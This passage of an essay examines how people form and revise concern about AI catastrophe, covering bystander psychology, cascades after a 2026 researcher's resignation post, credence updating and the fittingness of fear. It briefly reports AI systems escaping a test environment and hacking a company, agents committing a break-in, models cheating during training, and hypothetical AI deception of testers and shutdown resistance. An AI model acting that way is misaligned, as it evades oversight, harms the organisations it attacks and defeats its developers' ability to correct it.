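The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group hides private doubts and believes the others are as calm as they look. A student who wasn't sure about the smoke tried to look calm while glancing at the other two, who looked calm because they were doing the same. Latané and Darley also thought that people in groups do less because they assume someone else will act. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* calls this diffusion of responsibility. A person who leaves AI to the experts for that reason may do nothing about it while still thinking it dangerous.

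How much other people's calm should reassure us depends on whether they would have looked alarmed in real danger. Suppose that people on their own react to a real fire 75% of the time and to harmless steam 15% of the time. If two strangers each looked at the smoke alone, both would stay calm 72% of the time if it was steam (0.85²) but only 6% of the time if it was fire (0.25²). Their calm would be strong evidence of steam, and we should cut the odds of a fire to about a twelfth of what they were. Now suppose that people in a group react to a fire only 10% of the time and to steam 2% of the time. Both strangers would then stay calm 81% of the time if it was fire and 96% of the time if it was steam, so their calm should hardly change our minds.

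The podcast Skeptoid, however, describes a study of video footage of real public conflicts in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, most often when many people were around. A fight is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. People probably rely most on each other's reactions when they can't tell what they are looking at, and most of us can't tell with AI.

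### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

People who would sit through smoke leave when a fire alarm rings. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that smoke coming under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and concludes that the alarm mainly makes it socially safe to react. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He also argues that nothing will ever do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.

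Part of his case is historical. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane that flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. If leading researchers can't foresee a breakthrough, people who know less about the field are unlikely to.

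Any sign of AGI is also open to dispute. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without being generally intelligent, and a sceptic can say something similar after each new success. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has now managed all of them without any general agreement that AGI was imminent.

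Yudkowsky suspects that much of the hesitation to act has little to do with evidence. He asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agrees on what to do about it. If someone would find it much easier to act in that world, uncertainty about the date is probably not the reason they hesitate now.

One reader replied that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so perhaps we could choose a milestone in advance and train ourselves to respond to it. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm*, a software engineer describes a personal version of this. The engineer first considered a personal alarm more than three years earlier and felt ready to pull it in the summer of 2026. By then their employer had told them to stop writing code themselves, and an AI system had broken out of its test environment to hack a company.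 A personal alarm can prompt one person to act, but it can't assure them that anyone else has received the same signal.

### After September 2026

Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that better-known people had already said much the same. Jan Leike's post about safety when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. After Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

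The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #185*, calls this a preference cascade, in which people who had kept an opinion to themselves reveal it because others have started to. We would expect such a cascade if pluralistic ignorance had been hiding people's worry. Coxon's account supports this explanation. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, he said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

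Yudkowsky therefore seems to have underestimated how acceptable alarm could become without an undeniable sign. His narrower claim, that no sign would persuade everyone, has held up well. Within a week, commentators were calling the warnings a distraction, and people who believed them disagreed about what to do. Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

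He had also predicted that any general panic would come about by coincidence and through terrible reasoning, set off by a Hollywood film and focused on trivial dangers. He was wrong about the film and the trivial dangers, since Coxon was a researcher talking about extinction, but coincidence may have played a part. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. Public opinion turned against data centres, which house the computers that run AI, in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of people in polls opposed having one nearby. Resentment of data centres could make people readier to believe the worst of AI companies, but it has no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone. The break-in by OpenAI's agents does have some bearing on that, and it also happened between Sharma's warning and Coxon's, so we can't tell from a single episode how much the resentment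 and the break-in each contributed.

### Warnings in a calm voice

A warning can reach millions of people and still leave them unconvinced that the speaker means it. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, assumes that safety researchers are sincere and asks why they struggle to show it. He complains that Hubinger announced possible extinction in the tone of someone mentioning that many Anthropic employees like the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, gave about a 20% chance that AI would stop people living normally within a year, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. But he wrote this in a long, carefully qualified post.

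Wennerberg says he would be out of his mind if he believed in such odds. He finds the Stop AI protesters, some of whom have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, easier to understand. They seem a little mad to him, but nobody would doubt that they believe what they say.

A flat tone is poor evidence that someone doesn't believe what they are saying. Researchers who think about a danger every day have had years to get used to it, and those who found it too distressing have probably moved to other work. Patients expect doctors to be composed, so they don't conclude that a tumour is harmless when an oncologist gives the prognosis calmly. But few people have met an AI safety researcher or know how one normally talks, so they may mistake a researcher's calm for a lack of concern.

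Wennerberg's own explanation is that researchers have trained themselves to keep a cool head. He adds that they also take a hidden pleasure in the apocalypse, because fighting an army of machines would be glorious. His evidence is mostly how lurid some of their scenarios are, and the odds of extinction don't depend on whether anyone enjoys thinking about it.

Safety researchers disagree about how bluntly to describe the risk. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes one camp that thinks moderate language keeps academics, companies and governments listening. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the public is tired of cautious language and would respond to a blunt case. Each camp says what it believes and thinks that doing so is also the best publicity. They could both be right, about different audiences. But a speaker who drops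 qualifications to sound more sincere may claim more than they believe, as Shlegeris would if he left out the "maybe" before his 20%.

### Advertising and distraction

Other critics question the motives behind the warnings. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need investors to think their technology is the most powerful in history, and that warning it could wipe out civilisation makes it sound that powerful. He accepts that the danger may be real, but thinks a warning can work as an advertisement whether or not anyone intends it to. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports related suspicions that executives want to seem the best people to trust with AI and that they want regulation that suits big companies.

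Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets aside what the executives believe and argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid answering for harms AI already causes. She is also suspicious of the timing, because Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as people of all parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

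There are good replies, at least on behalf of the researchers. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan for making superintelligence safe, which is an odd thing to tell investors, and Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell that week. People were already making the argument in the 1990s, when no company had anything to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, published on the day of Anthropic's stock market launch, reports that Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity.

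The executives are harder to defend. TechCentral.ie points out that Altman and Musk had recently attended a meeting in North Carolina where the US government urged other countries not to interfere with AI.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea that reading about extinction stops people worrying about present harms. Lennard complains that executives can steer what senators spend their time on. That would be a reason to manage hearings better, but it wouldn't be evidence about how likely extinction is.

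### How much should a speaker's interest count?

A statement is evidence for a danger to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to make it if the danger were real. In the language of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(statement if the danger is real) / P(statement if it isn't)

A financial interest matters because it makes the speaker more likely to give the warning even if there is no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If an executive would give the warning 60% of the time when the danger is real and 50% of the time when it isn't, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate only to about 6%. Suppose instead that the warning comes from a researcher who gives up a job and valuable shares to speak, and that the chance of the researcher doing so is 5% if the danger is real and 1% if it isn't. The listener's estimate should then rise to about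 21%. These figures are invented, and a real listener would also have to judge how much the researcher was in a position to know.

If an executive would say the same thing whether or not the danger was real, the fraction is 1, and the listener should ignore the statement. People often mistakenly treat a self-serving warning as a sign of safety, which it would be only if companies were more likely to warn about harmless products than dangerous ones. Tobacco companies did spend decades denying that cigarettes were deadly, but a critic would need to show that AI companies behave the same way.

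People who offer reassurance can have an interest too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the case for catastrophe in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which they published on the website of Mechanize. By their account, critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world, and they have an obvious interest in those critics being wrong. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should treat the essay's reassurance with the same caution, then read the arguments on both sides.

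### When worried people talk to each other

Other people's alarm can mislead us as easily as their calm. People who lean the same way tend to become more extreme after discussing a subject together, an effect called group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of residents from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss political questions, including whether the United States should sign an international treaty on global warming. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after the discussion. The Boulder groups became more strongly in favour of the treaty, the Colorado Springs groups became more strongly opposed, and the members of each group agreed with one another more than before.

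Discussion among worried people can raise their concern even when everyone is honest. Suppose eight friends each know three reasons to fear AI and one reason not to, all different. After an evening's discussion, each has heard 24 reasons for fear and 8 for calm. The balance is still three to one, but 24 reasons feel like a much stronger case than three. The friends have learned something, so they may be right to become somewhat more worried, as long as they remember that eight sceptics could have collected 24 reasons for calm the same way. People also want approval, and in a worried group few want to be the one who takes the danger least seriously.

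The choice of members can make a group look alarmed before anyone speaks. Imagine that 1,000 people hear the case for AI risk, that their average credence is 5%, and that only the 50 who come out above 20% go to work on it. A survey of the 50 would then find an average above 20%, even if they had learned nothing since. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, said that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they tend to be, as TechCentral.ie reports. Senior staff may be more worried because they know more, or because less worried colleagues lost interest and left. (Some of the most worried people also leave, as Coxon did, or refuse to work for an AI company at all, which would make the remaining staff look calmer.)

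Listeners can then count the same evidence several times. Within days, Hubinger, Marks and a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, had supported Coxon's account. Suppose one such statement should double a listener's odds. Four independent statements would multiply the odds by 16, raising a probability of 5% to about 46%. But if all four people formed their views from the same internal results and conversations, their statements together would be worth little more than one, and the probability should rise only to about 10%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since colleagues do check each other's reasoning and sometimes disagree.

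Listeners learn more from a speaker who gives evidence than from one who only agrees with them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He bases this partly on how AI models cheat during training and what OpenAI's agents did during the July break-in, so listeners can examine his reasons rather than just count him as one more worried person.

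On a larger scale, Lichtenberg draws on what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. In an information cascade, people sensibly copy what others appear to think, until so many are copying that their apparent agreement provides very little information. Either cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so the 100 million views of Coxon's post are no reason to believe him more than Sharma, who had about 1 million. Copying can also spread calm, as it did among the students in the smoke.

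According to Arc Digital, the people who dominate AI safety believe that a superintelligence will soon take over the world, with a certainty and devotion that resemble religion. That may be true of some of them, but Hubinger's estimate is 10% and Shlegeris's is "maybe 20%", so both think this probably won't happen. We would expect group polarisation in a close community with its own vocabulary and shared fears. That gives outsiders a good reason to check its members' arguments carefully, but they would still have to find a flaw in those arguments to reject them.

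### A danger as a political badge

Beliefs about a danger can also show which side a person is on. Identity-protective reasoning is motivated reasoning in which a person's standing in a group is at stake. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that one voter's opinion about climate change makes practically no difference to the climate, but voters can lose friends by holding an opinion their friends reject, so they have more to gain from agreeing with their friends than from being right.

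Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested this against the simpler idea that people disagree about climate change because some don't understand the science. They surveyed 1,540 Americans and found that those with the best scientific knowledge and numerical skills were more divided along cultural lines. One explanation is that they used their skills to defend their group's position. Another is that well-informed people on each side trust different sources and know better what those sources say.

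Concern about a danger can become partisan even when the science behind it isn't political, as with climate change. This happens when well-known people on one side take up the concern and their opponents reject it, so that everyone else can infer what people like them are supposed to think. In *AI #189*, Zvi Mowshowitz claims that opponents of AI safety are trying to cause this by attacking effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, many of whose members work on AI risk. He calls their aim "negative polarization", meaning that people reject a view because they dislike those who hold it. Mowshowitz is himself worried about AI risk, and some of these critics may simply object to the movement, but their attacks could have the same effect whatever their motives.

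American politicians have not yet divided clearly along party lines over AI. Cruz and Sanders agree on very little else. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, but the governors who moved to pause or restrict data centres in the summer of 2026 included Republican Greg Abbott and Democrat Josh Shapiro. Among the public, however, YouGov has found a split between liberals and conservatives.

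People on the same political side can also divide over extinction risk. Wennerberg went to a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of technology companies who has called the apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline". When Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. They saw fear of extinction as a sign that the companies had fooled you. Anyone there who privately took the danger seriously would have had a good reason to keep quiet.

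## What it means for fear to track the evidence

Ben's colleagues, his political friends and the hope of a cure for his sister could all change how worried he is without giving him any evidence about whether AI is dangerous. To call such a change a mistake, we need to know how his worry should have changed, and the answer is different for credence and felt fear. Probability theory strictly limits how people may expect their credences to change. It doesn't apply to fear, and philosophers disagree about whether fear should last as long as the danger does.

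### Today's credence and tomorrow's

In the 2023 essay where he described believing in AI risk without feeling it, Carlsmith also asked what people should think now about AI models they haven't yet seen. His example was GPT-6, which didn't exist yet. Suppose Clara is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't.

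To find her credence today, imagine 100 equally likely futures. GPT-6 is scary smart in 80 of them, and 40 of those end in catastrophe. It is less impressive in the other 20, and 2 of those end in catastrophe. That makes 42 bad futures out of 100, so her credence should be 42%:

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42

When GPT-6 comes out, Clara will find out which group of futures she is in, and her credence will move to either 50% or 10%. But finding out doesn't change how many of the 100 futures end badly. The average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one, must therefore equal the credence she has now. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. For any claim H and any possible observation E:

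P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Here P(H | E) is the credence she would have in H after observing E.

Carlsmith worries that people break this rule because distant dangers don't frighten them. If someone asks Clara about GPT-6 years in advance, she may consult her gut, feel little fear, and put the chance of catastrophe at only 20% even if the model is scary smart. If she puts it at 10% otherwise, and thinks a scary smart model is 80% likely, her overall credence is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, and although it is only as smart as she expected, her credence nearly triples to 50%.

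Clara could lose money this way. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, ignoring the difficulty of collecting. She agrees in advance to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, because she expects to value the ticket at only $20 in that case. GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, and she sells the ticket as agreed, but she now values it at $50. If she buys it back at that price, she has lost $20 whether or not the catastrophe happens.

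Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in his own report. He gave a 65% chance that the relevant systems would exist by 2070 and a 5% chance of a catastrophe by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% once the systems existed (0.05 ÷ 0.65). On reflection, he expected to be very scared, not 92% confident of survival, when facing billions of machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion. If he had expected to put the risk at 30% by that point, for example, his estimate in the report should have been about 20% (0.65 × 0.30).

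### Which way will the evidence point?

Under this rule, only the average change has to be zero, so people can still predict whether they will probably become more or less worried. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her credence will rise to 100%. She can't add the extra percentage point in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. Likewise, if Clara starts from 42%, she has an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, so the average change is zero.

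Usually, people should expect new evidence to move them towards what they already think is true. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and he hears that researchers are about to test new models for hidden deception. He thinks the test has a 30% chance of finding some if AI will cause a catastrophe, and a 5% chance if it won't. Finding deception would raise his credence in a catastrophe to 60%, and finding none would lower it to just under 16%. He should be 90% sure that the test will find none and leave him less worried.

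Ben also has to accept that small reduction when it comes. Carlsmith recalls a 2018 conversation in which a worried person said, more or less, that experiments could add to their concern but only abstract arguments could relieve it. That reasoning is inconsistent, because if finding deception would make Ben more worried, then looking for it and finding none must make him less worried, if only slightly.

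A sceptic about AI risk should therefore usually expect to become more sceptical over time, and one who keeps getting more worried has some reason to suspect an earlier mistake. But there are exceptions, including one that Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver. If there isn't one, she will learn this from a sign after the first mile. If there is one, she thinks it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her credence that she will die is therefore 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%.

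She also expects, with 80% confidence, to pass the first mile without seeing the sign, which would raise her credence to 10%. So she can predict that she will probably become more worried about something she still thinks is unlikely. She shouldn't raise her credence to 10% now, because there is a 20% chance that she will see the sign and stop worrying completely.

Some people's beliefs about AI have the same structure. They think AGI will probably arrive by 2070, that it will then carry a small risk, and that nobody will be able to learn much about that risk until late. Each year of rapid progress makes it less likely that AI will stall, so they grow more worried. If AGI arrives and turns out to be safe, they will worry less again.

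Worry can rise only so far in this way. If someone gives AGI a better than even chance of arriving, then learning that it will arrive can't by itself double the probability they give to a catastrophe. The woman in the boat goes from 8% to 10%. The missing sign could not explain a jump to 50%, because she had expected it to be missing. Her case also depends on a big waterfall sounding just like a small one from a mile away. There will probably be earlier clues about AI, such as whether systems try to deceive their testers. People who expect AGI to turn out safe should therefore expect some of those clues to reassure them.

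### How far a credence can be expected to grow

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely people can think it is that they will become much more worried. Suppose Anna, who is at 2%, thought there was a 30% chance that she would one day be at 20%. Even if her credence fell to zero in every other case, her average later credence would be 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%, which is three times her present credence. To be consistent, she can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 20%. In general, for a credence *p* and any number *k* greater than 1:

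*p* ≥ P(credence reaches *kp*) × *kp*, so P(credence reaches *kp*) ≤ 1/*k*

So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever grow tenfold. This holds over any length of time. Suppose Anna writes down her credence on the first day it reaches 20%, or at the end of her life if it never does. Since the change on any given day averages zero, the number she writes down must still average 2%, so the chance that her credence ever reaches 20% is at most 10%.

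Ben can consistently expect that he will probably agree with Anna one day, but Anna has to expect that she will probably never agree with Ben. Ben's credence in a catastrophe is 20%, so his credence that there won't be one is 80%. To agree with Anna, whose credence in a catastrophe is 2%, he would have to raise that 80% to 98%. This is an increase of less than a quarter, and he can consistently believe there is up to an 82% chance that he will make it.

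The limit is severe for very small credences. The philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Carlsmith points out that someone with this credence should give at most a one in 10,000 chance to ever reaching 0.2%. The chance of ever reaching 1% should be no more than one in 50,000. If they also thought GPT-6 would more likely than not be very impressive, seeing an impressive GPT-6 shouldn't raise their credence above 0.00004%. Thorstad has since called his number too generous, and he doubts that anyone can usefully estimate this risk at all, an objection the limit doesn't address.

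Other sceptics say they are waiting for a particular sign that the concern is respectable. Suppose someone puts the risk below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. Suppose they also think there is a 10% chance that one will do so within ten years, and that they would then put the risk above 1%. Their estimate should already be above 0.1%, because that possibility alone contributes more than 10% of 1%.

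For people who are nearly certain of doom, the same limit applies to their credence in survival. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a catastrophe should think it at most 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99% or lower. Yudkowsky's estimate is over 95%. Someone at exactly 95% should give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 50%, whether because of a discovery about how to control AI, an agreement between governments, or anything else, since their credence in survival would have to grow tenfold.

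### Should we trust our later selves?

 

All this assumes that Clara should take seriously the 50% she will feel when she meets GPT-6. The phobic flyer shouldn't trust the panic he will feel on board, because he will have learned nothing new about the plane by then. So he has no reason to raise his estimate while he is still at home.

Carlsmith accepts this and says that people have to use their judgement. He generally trusts his later self, who will have much more information. He also thinks that people sometimes have to encounter something to understand it. For example, a soldier knows what a casualty is in a way that a journalist with the right numbers may not. He trusts his later self whether he becomes more or less afraid, so if he meets a very powerful AI and finds it less scary than he expected, he will treat that as evidence that he was missing something.

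However, the soldier understands better than the journalist how bad war is, while Clara's 50% estimates how likely a catastrophe is. She can decide whether to trust it by asking what she would have learned by then. If she expects to see GPT-6 make long-term plans and hide them from its makers, the 50% rests on evidence, and she should take it into account now. If she expects only to see that a machine she thought would be clever is clever, and to feel a chill, she may be making the same mistake as the flyer. She can tell from the rule that 18% now and 50% later don't fit together, but not which of them to change.

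People can also react too little to what they see up close. Carlsmith suspects that when a machine does something people used to find alarming, it doesn't feel like the frightening future they had imagined because their everyday lives haven't changed.

Another difficulty is that the rule describes an ideal reasoner who has already thought of every argument, so only new facts can change her mind. Real people can change their minds just by thinking. A chess player may give White an even chance, study the board for ten more minutes and see a forced win, although no piece has moved. Clara might likewise drop from 42% to 15% after reading an objection that had never occurred to her, even if she had been careful before. Still, if she expects the arguments she hasn't heard to make her more worried on average, she should be more worried already.

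Soon after Carlsmith published his estimate of the risk, he more than doubled it, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely when he published. He isn't sure whether he met surprising evidence or had simply been wrong, and he recommends that people in this position just admit the mistake. Suppose a sceptic who put the risk at 0.00002% comes to think that 20% is about right. That is a millionfold increase, but it would be foolish to keep the low estimate for the sake of consistency, because a bad original estimate is much more likely than a one-in-a-million event.

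Very small probability estimates are also too noisy to rely on much. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. The second number is ten billion times higher, so by the 1/*k* limit the change should have been almost impossible. But the person has learned nothing new and just meant "no" both times. Someone who gives a tiny number for AI risk may mean little more than that. It would be more useful to ask whether they would be astonished to find themselves estimating 1% in five years. If they wouldn't be, their tiny number doesn't represent what they think.

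Larger estimates are noisy too. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for worry seems to depend on a very specific story. An ideal reasoner whose estimate was 1% would think it unlikely to ever reach 10%, let alone to move back and forth between the two. Grace suggested that people may be able to keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimates depend on different considerations on different days. If so, a single day's estimate is a poor record of what a person believes, and the average of estimates written down every week would be a better one. A large change in that average over a year needs an explanation, but a pessimistic estimate on a single day doesn't.

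### What makes fear fitting

A person whose credences are perfectly consistent could still be too frightened or not frightened enough. Philosophers often discuss this as a question of whether an emotion is fitting, meaning that it represents its object correctly. Fear represents something as dangerous, so it is fitting when that thing is dangerous. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson did much to clarify this idea in a 2000 paper. According to a review of their later work, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calling something fearsome means that it merits fear, not that it causes fear.

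A fitting emotion can still be a bad one to have. It may be wrong to laugh at a sexist joke even if the joke is funny. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. People can make a similar mistake about AI if they argue that there is little to be afraid of because fear is bad for mental health. Campaigners make the opposite mistake if they think that fear must be fitting because it gets people to act.

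An emotion can also be the right one for a situation but too strong or too weak. Someone who is mildly nervous on a sinking ship has too little fear, and someone who screams at a wasp probably has too much. It is harder to say how much fear would fit a 2% chance of human extinction.

The right amount of fear surely depends partly on probability. Peet and Pitcovski, in *Emotion, Attention, and Reason*, describe a climber who notices that her bolts are rusty, then that her rope is fraying, then that the rock is crumbling under her hands. Each discovery makes more fear fitting, although a fall would be no worse than before. So if Anna's credence dropped from 2% to 0.2%, she should be less afraid. It doesn't follow that she should be exactly a tenth as afraid, since it isn't clear what that would mean.

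It is harder for fear to scale with how bad an outcome would be. People offered little more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. In *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, Moller (2025) compares our emotions to a camera that can't capture both pure black and the brightness of the sun. Once people feel terrible about ten deaths, they can't feel a thousand times more terrible about 10,000. Moller sees this as simply a limitation of our emotions, and thinks it would be silly to look for a reason why each further death should matter less.

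It seems more sensible to ask that people's fears rank dangers roughly correctly when they think about each one equally carefully than to ask that fear be proportional to the number of lives at stake. Nobody, including Anna on her worst night, could be frightened enough of extinction to meet the proportional standard, so it is not much use for criticising anyone. Someone who dreads a visit to the dentist but feels nothing after an hour of thinking about a 20% chance of extinction fails even the easier standard of ranking dangers correctly.

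Whether people can do anything about a danger shouldn't affect whether fear is fitting, unless what they can do makes them safer. Passengers on a crashing plane can do nothing, and their fear is still fitting. But being able to act does affect whether fear is useful. Fear alerts people and prepares them to act, which could save a climber who still has time to retreat but doesn't help the passengers. Someone who thinks they can do nothing about AI may therefore have a good practical reason to want their fear to go away, but being unable to act is no reason to think the fear is mistaken.

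### Grief that fades while its reason remains

Even if some fear of AI is fitting now, it isn't obvious how long it should last. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in relation to grief. Marušić's *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018) begins with his mother's sudden death at 55. He grieved intensely and thought he always would, but within a few weeks he was living much as he had before. Years later he felt hardly any grief. This seemed right to him, but it also puzzled him. He had grieved because his mother was dead. She was still dead, and he still loved her, so he seemed to have as much reason to grieve as ever.

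He had to get on with his life, look after his children and do his job, but Marušić argues that these are the wrong kind of reasons to stop grieving. They explain why it was good for him to stop, but not why there was less to grieve about. In the same way, the fact that a belief makes someone miserable is no evidence that it is false.

He also doesn't think that the passage of time is enough. Suppose a car accident kills your mother and puts you in a coma for ten years. When you wake up and hear that she is dead, it is no comfort that she died ten years ago. This suggests that what matters is having grieved, so one might think of grief as healing, or as work that people eventually finish. But grieving doesn't remove the reason for grief the way weeding a garden removes the reason for weeding.

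Marušić concludes that reasons for grief do expire. He rejects the view that they never do, and that everyone who recovers is making a mistake, as unrealistic about human beings, because it would make grief that never eases the rational response to a death. But he thinks we can't fully understand why the reasons expire. When he grieves, he thinks about his mother, whereas when he asks why his grief is fading, he thinks about his own psychology. He calls this "double vision" because he can't bring the two views together.

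Oded Na'aman argues that feeling some emotions uses up the reasons for them, so having grieved for long enough can itself make it fitting to grieve less. Moller objects with the example of a new parent who is overjoyed for a few weeks and then goes back to normal. Some months later, the parent is crushed when a journal rejects their article, then looks at the baby and feels intensely happy again. If the first weeks of joy had used up the reason for it, this happiness would be unfitting, which seems absurd. Moller also doubts that anyone could explain why grief should fade after about three months instead of two hours or ten years, except by pointing out that this is roughly what happens.

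Moller thinks that faded emotions often don't fit the situation, and that this is nothing to worry about. Emotions have to reset to work. A person who became furious with a parent at ten and stayed that way could never register a new offence, just as an alarm that nobody can switch off can't detect the next burglar. So people stop responding to losses that are as great as ever. Moller regards this as a kind of blindness, but one we can't avoid and don't need to justify.

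Peet and Pitcovski defend the more reassuring view that people have to respond only to the reasons they are attending to. They borrow the philosopher Jane Friedman's example of a woman counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could form hundreds of other beliefs from what she sees and hears, but she would lose count, and she isn't irrational for ignoring most of it. In the same way, someone who has lost a parent has good reason to think about the loss at first, when they have to rearrange their life around it. Later, they have more reason to think about other things. If a familiar smell brings the loss back to mind, they may feel intense sadness again, and the sadness will still be fitting.

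### From grief to fear

New Books Network's *On the Temporality of Emotions* describes a later book in which Marušić treats the puzzle as a general feature of our mental lives. Unlike a death, however, a danger can shrink, so fading fear isn't always puzzling. If Ben becomes less afraid after a strong rebuttal lowers his credence from 20% to 3%, there is nothing to explain. The puzzle arises for Anna, who can sleep again after a year although she still puts the risk at 2%.

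Na'aman's idea seems less plausible for fear than for grief. Moller mentions soldiers who at first jumped at every bang in the trenches and later just lit a cigarette. Fearing Monday's shells didn't make Tuesday's less dangerous, so it is hard to see how the soldiers could have used up their reason for fear. Moller's own explanation applies easily, since a soldier who was always as frightened as possible couldn't be alerted to an unusually close shell. On this view, Anna's calm doesn't fit the danger, but we should expect it in any creature whose fear has to respond to new threats.

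Peet and Pitcovski give an example closer to AI. This year's family gathering ended in a terrible argument, and it is your turn to host the next one. You feel anxious at first, forget about it for most of the year, and feel anxious again as the date approaches. Halfway through the year, a friend would be wrong to tell you that you had nothing to worry about. Better advice would be to forget about it for now. Ben, who has set up his monthly payment and seldom thinks about AI, could be following the same advice.

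This account seems right about much everyday calm, but it would excuse too much if people could attend to whatever they liked. A woman who finds a lump and refuses to think about it may feel no fear, but she has still made a serious mistake. Peet and Pitcovski can say that her mistake is in what she attends to, since she has strong practical reasons to think about the lump. An AI researcher who avoids alarming papers while deciding what to work on could be making the same mistake. Moller's explanation works better than this account for the soldier and his cigarette, since the soldier may be well aware of the shells and still not feel afraid.

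The family gathering also has a date, which will bring it back to mind in time to prepare. Nobody knows the date of an AI catastrophe, or whether there will be one. Someone who decides to forget about AI for now may therefore never reach an obvious moment to think about it again, unless they choose one in advance.

Anna could spend an hour going through her reasons for thinking that the risk is 2% and see whether they still trouble her. If they do, her calm nights don't show that she has stopped responding to the danger. If they don't, her fear may have returned to its usual level, as the soldiers' did, or she may no longer believe the 2%. She can find out which by reviewing those reasons again and making a new estimate without starting from the 2%.

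## Arguments for becoming less concerned

If a good argument had lowered Anna's 2% estimate, it would fully explain her calm. Sceptics offer several arguments, and some of the clearest come from the eleven sceptics who spent two months of 2023 debating eleven worried participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full report on that project, collects both sides' arguments. Most of the sceptics' points are reasons to think a catastrophe less likely. A separate argument, about tiny probabilities, is a reason to give the danger less weight even if one's estimate of its likelihood stays the same.

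### Years without a disaster

People have used AI widely for several years, and it has not caused a catastrophe. This is reassuring only to the extent that the world would look different by now if AI were dangerous.

Suppose Ben's 20% is his credence that he lives in a dangerous world, one where AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. He decides to watch for a warning incident over the next few years, such as an AI system that takes over computers and resists shutdown. He thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing no such incident if the world is dangerous, and a 95% chance if it is safe. Out of 1,000 worlds like his, 200 are dangerous and 120 of those stay quiet, while 800 are safe and 760 of those stay quiet. So if nothing happens:

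P(dangerous | silence) = 120 / (120 + 760) ≈ 14%

If there is an incident, he is in one of the other 120 worlds, of which 80 are dangerous and 40 are safe:

P(dangerous | incident) = 80 / (80 + 40) ≈ 67%

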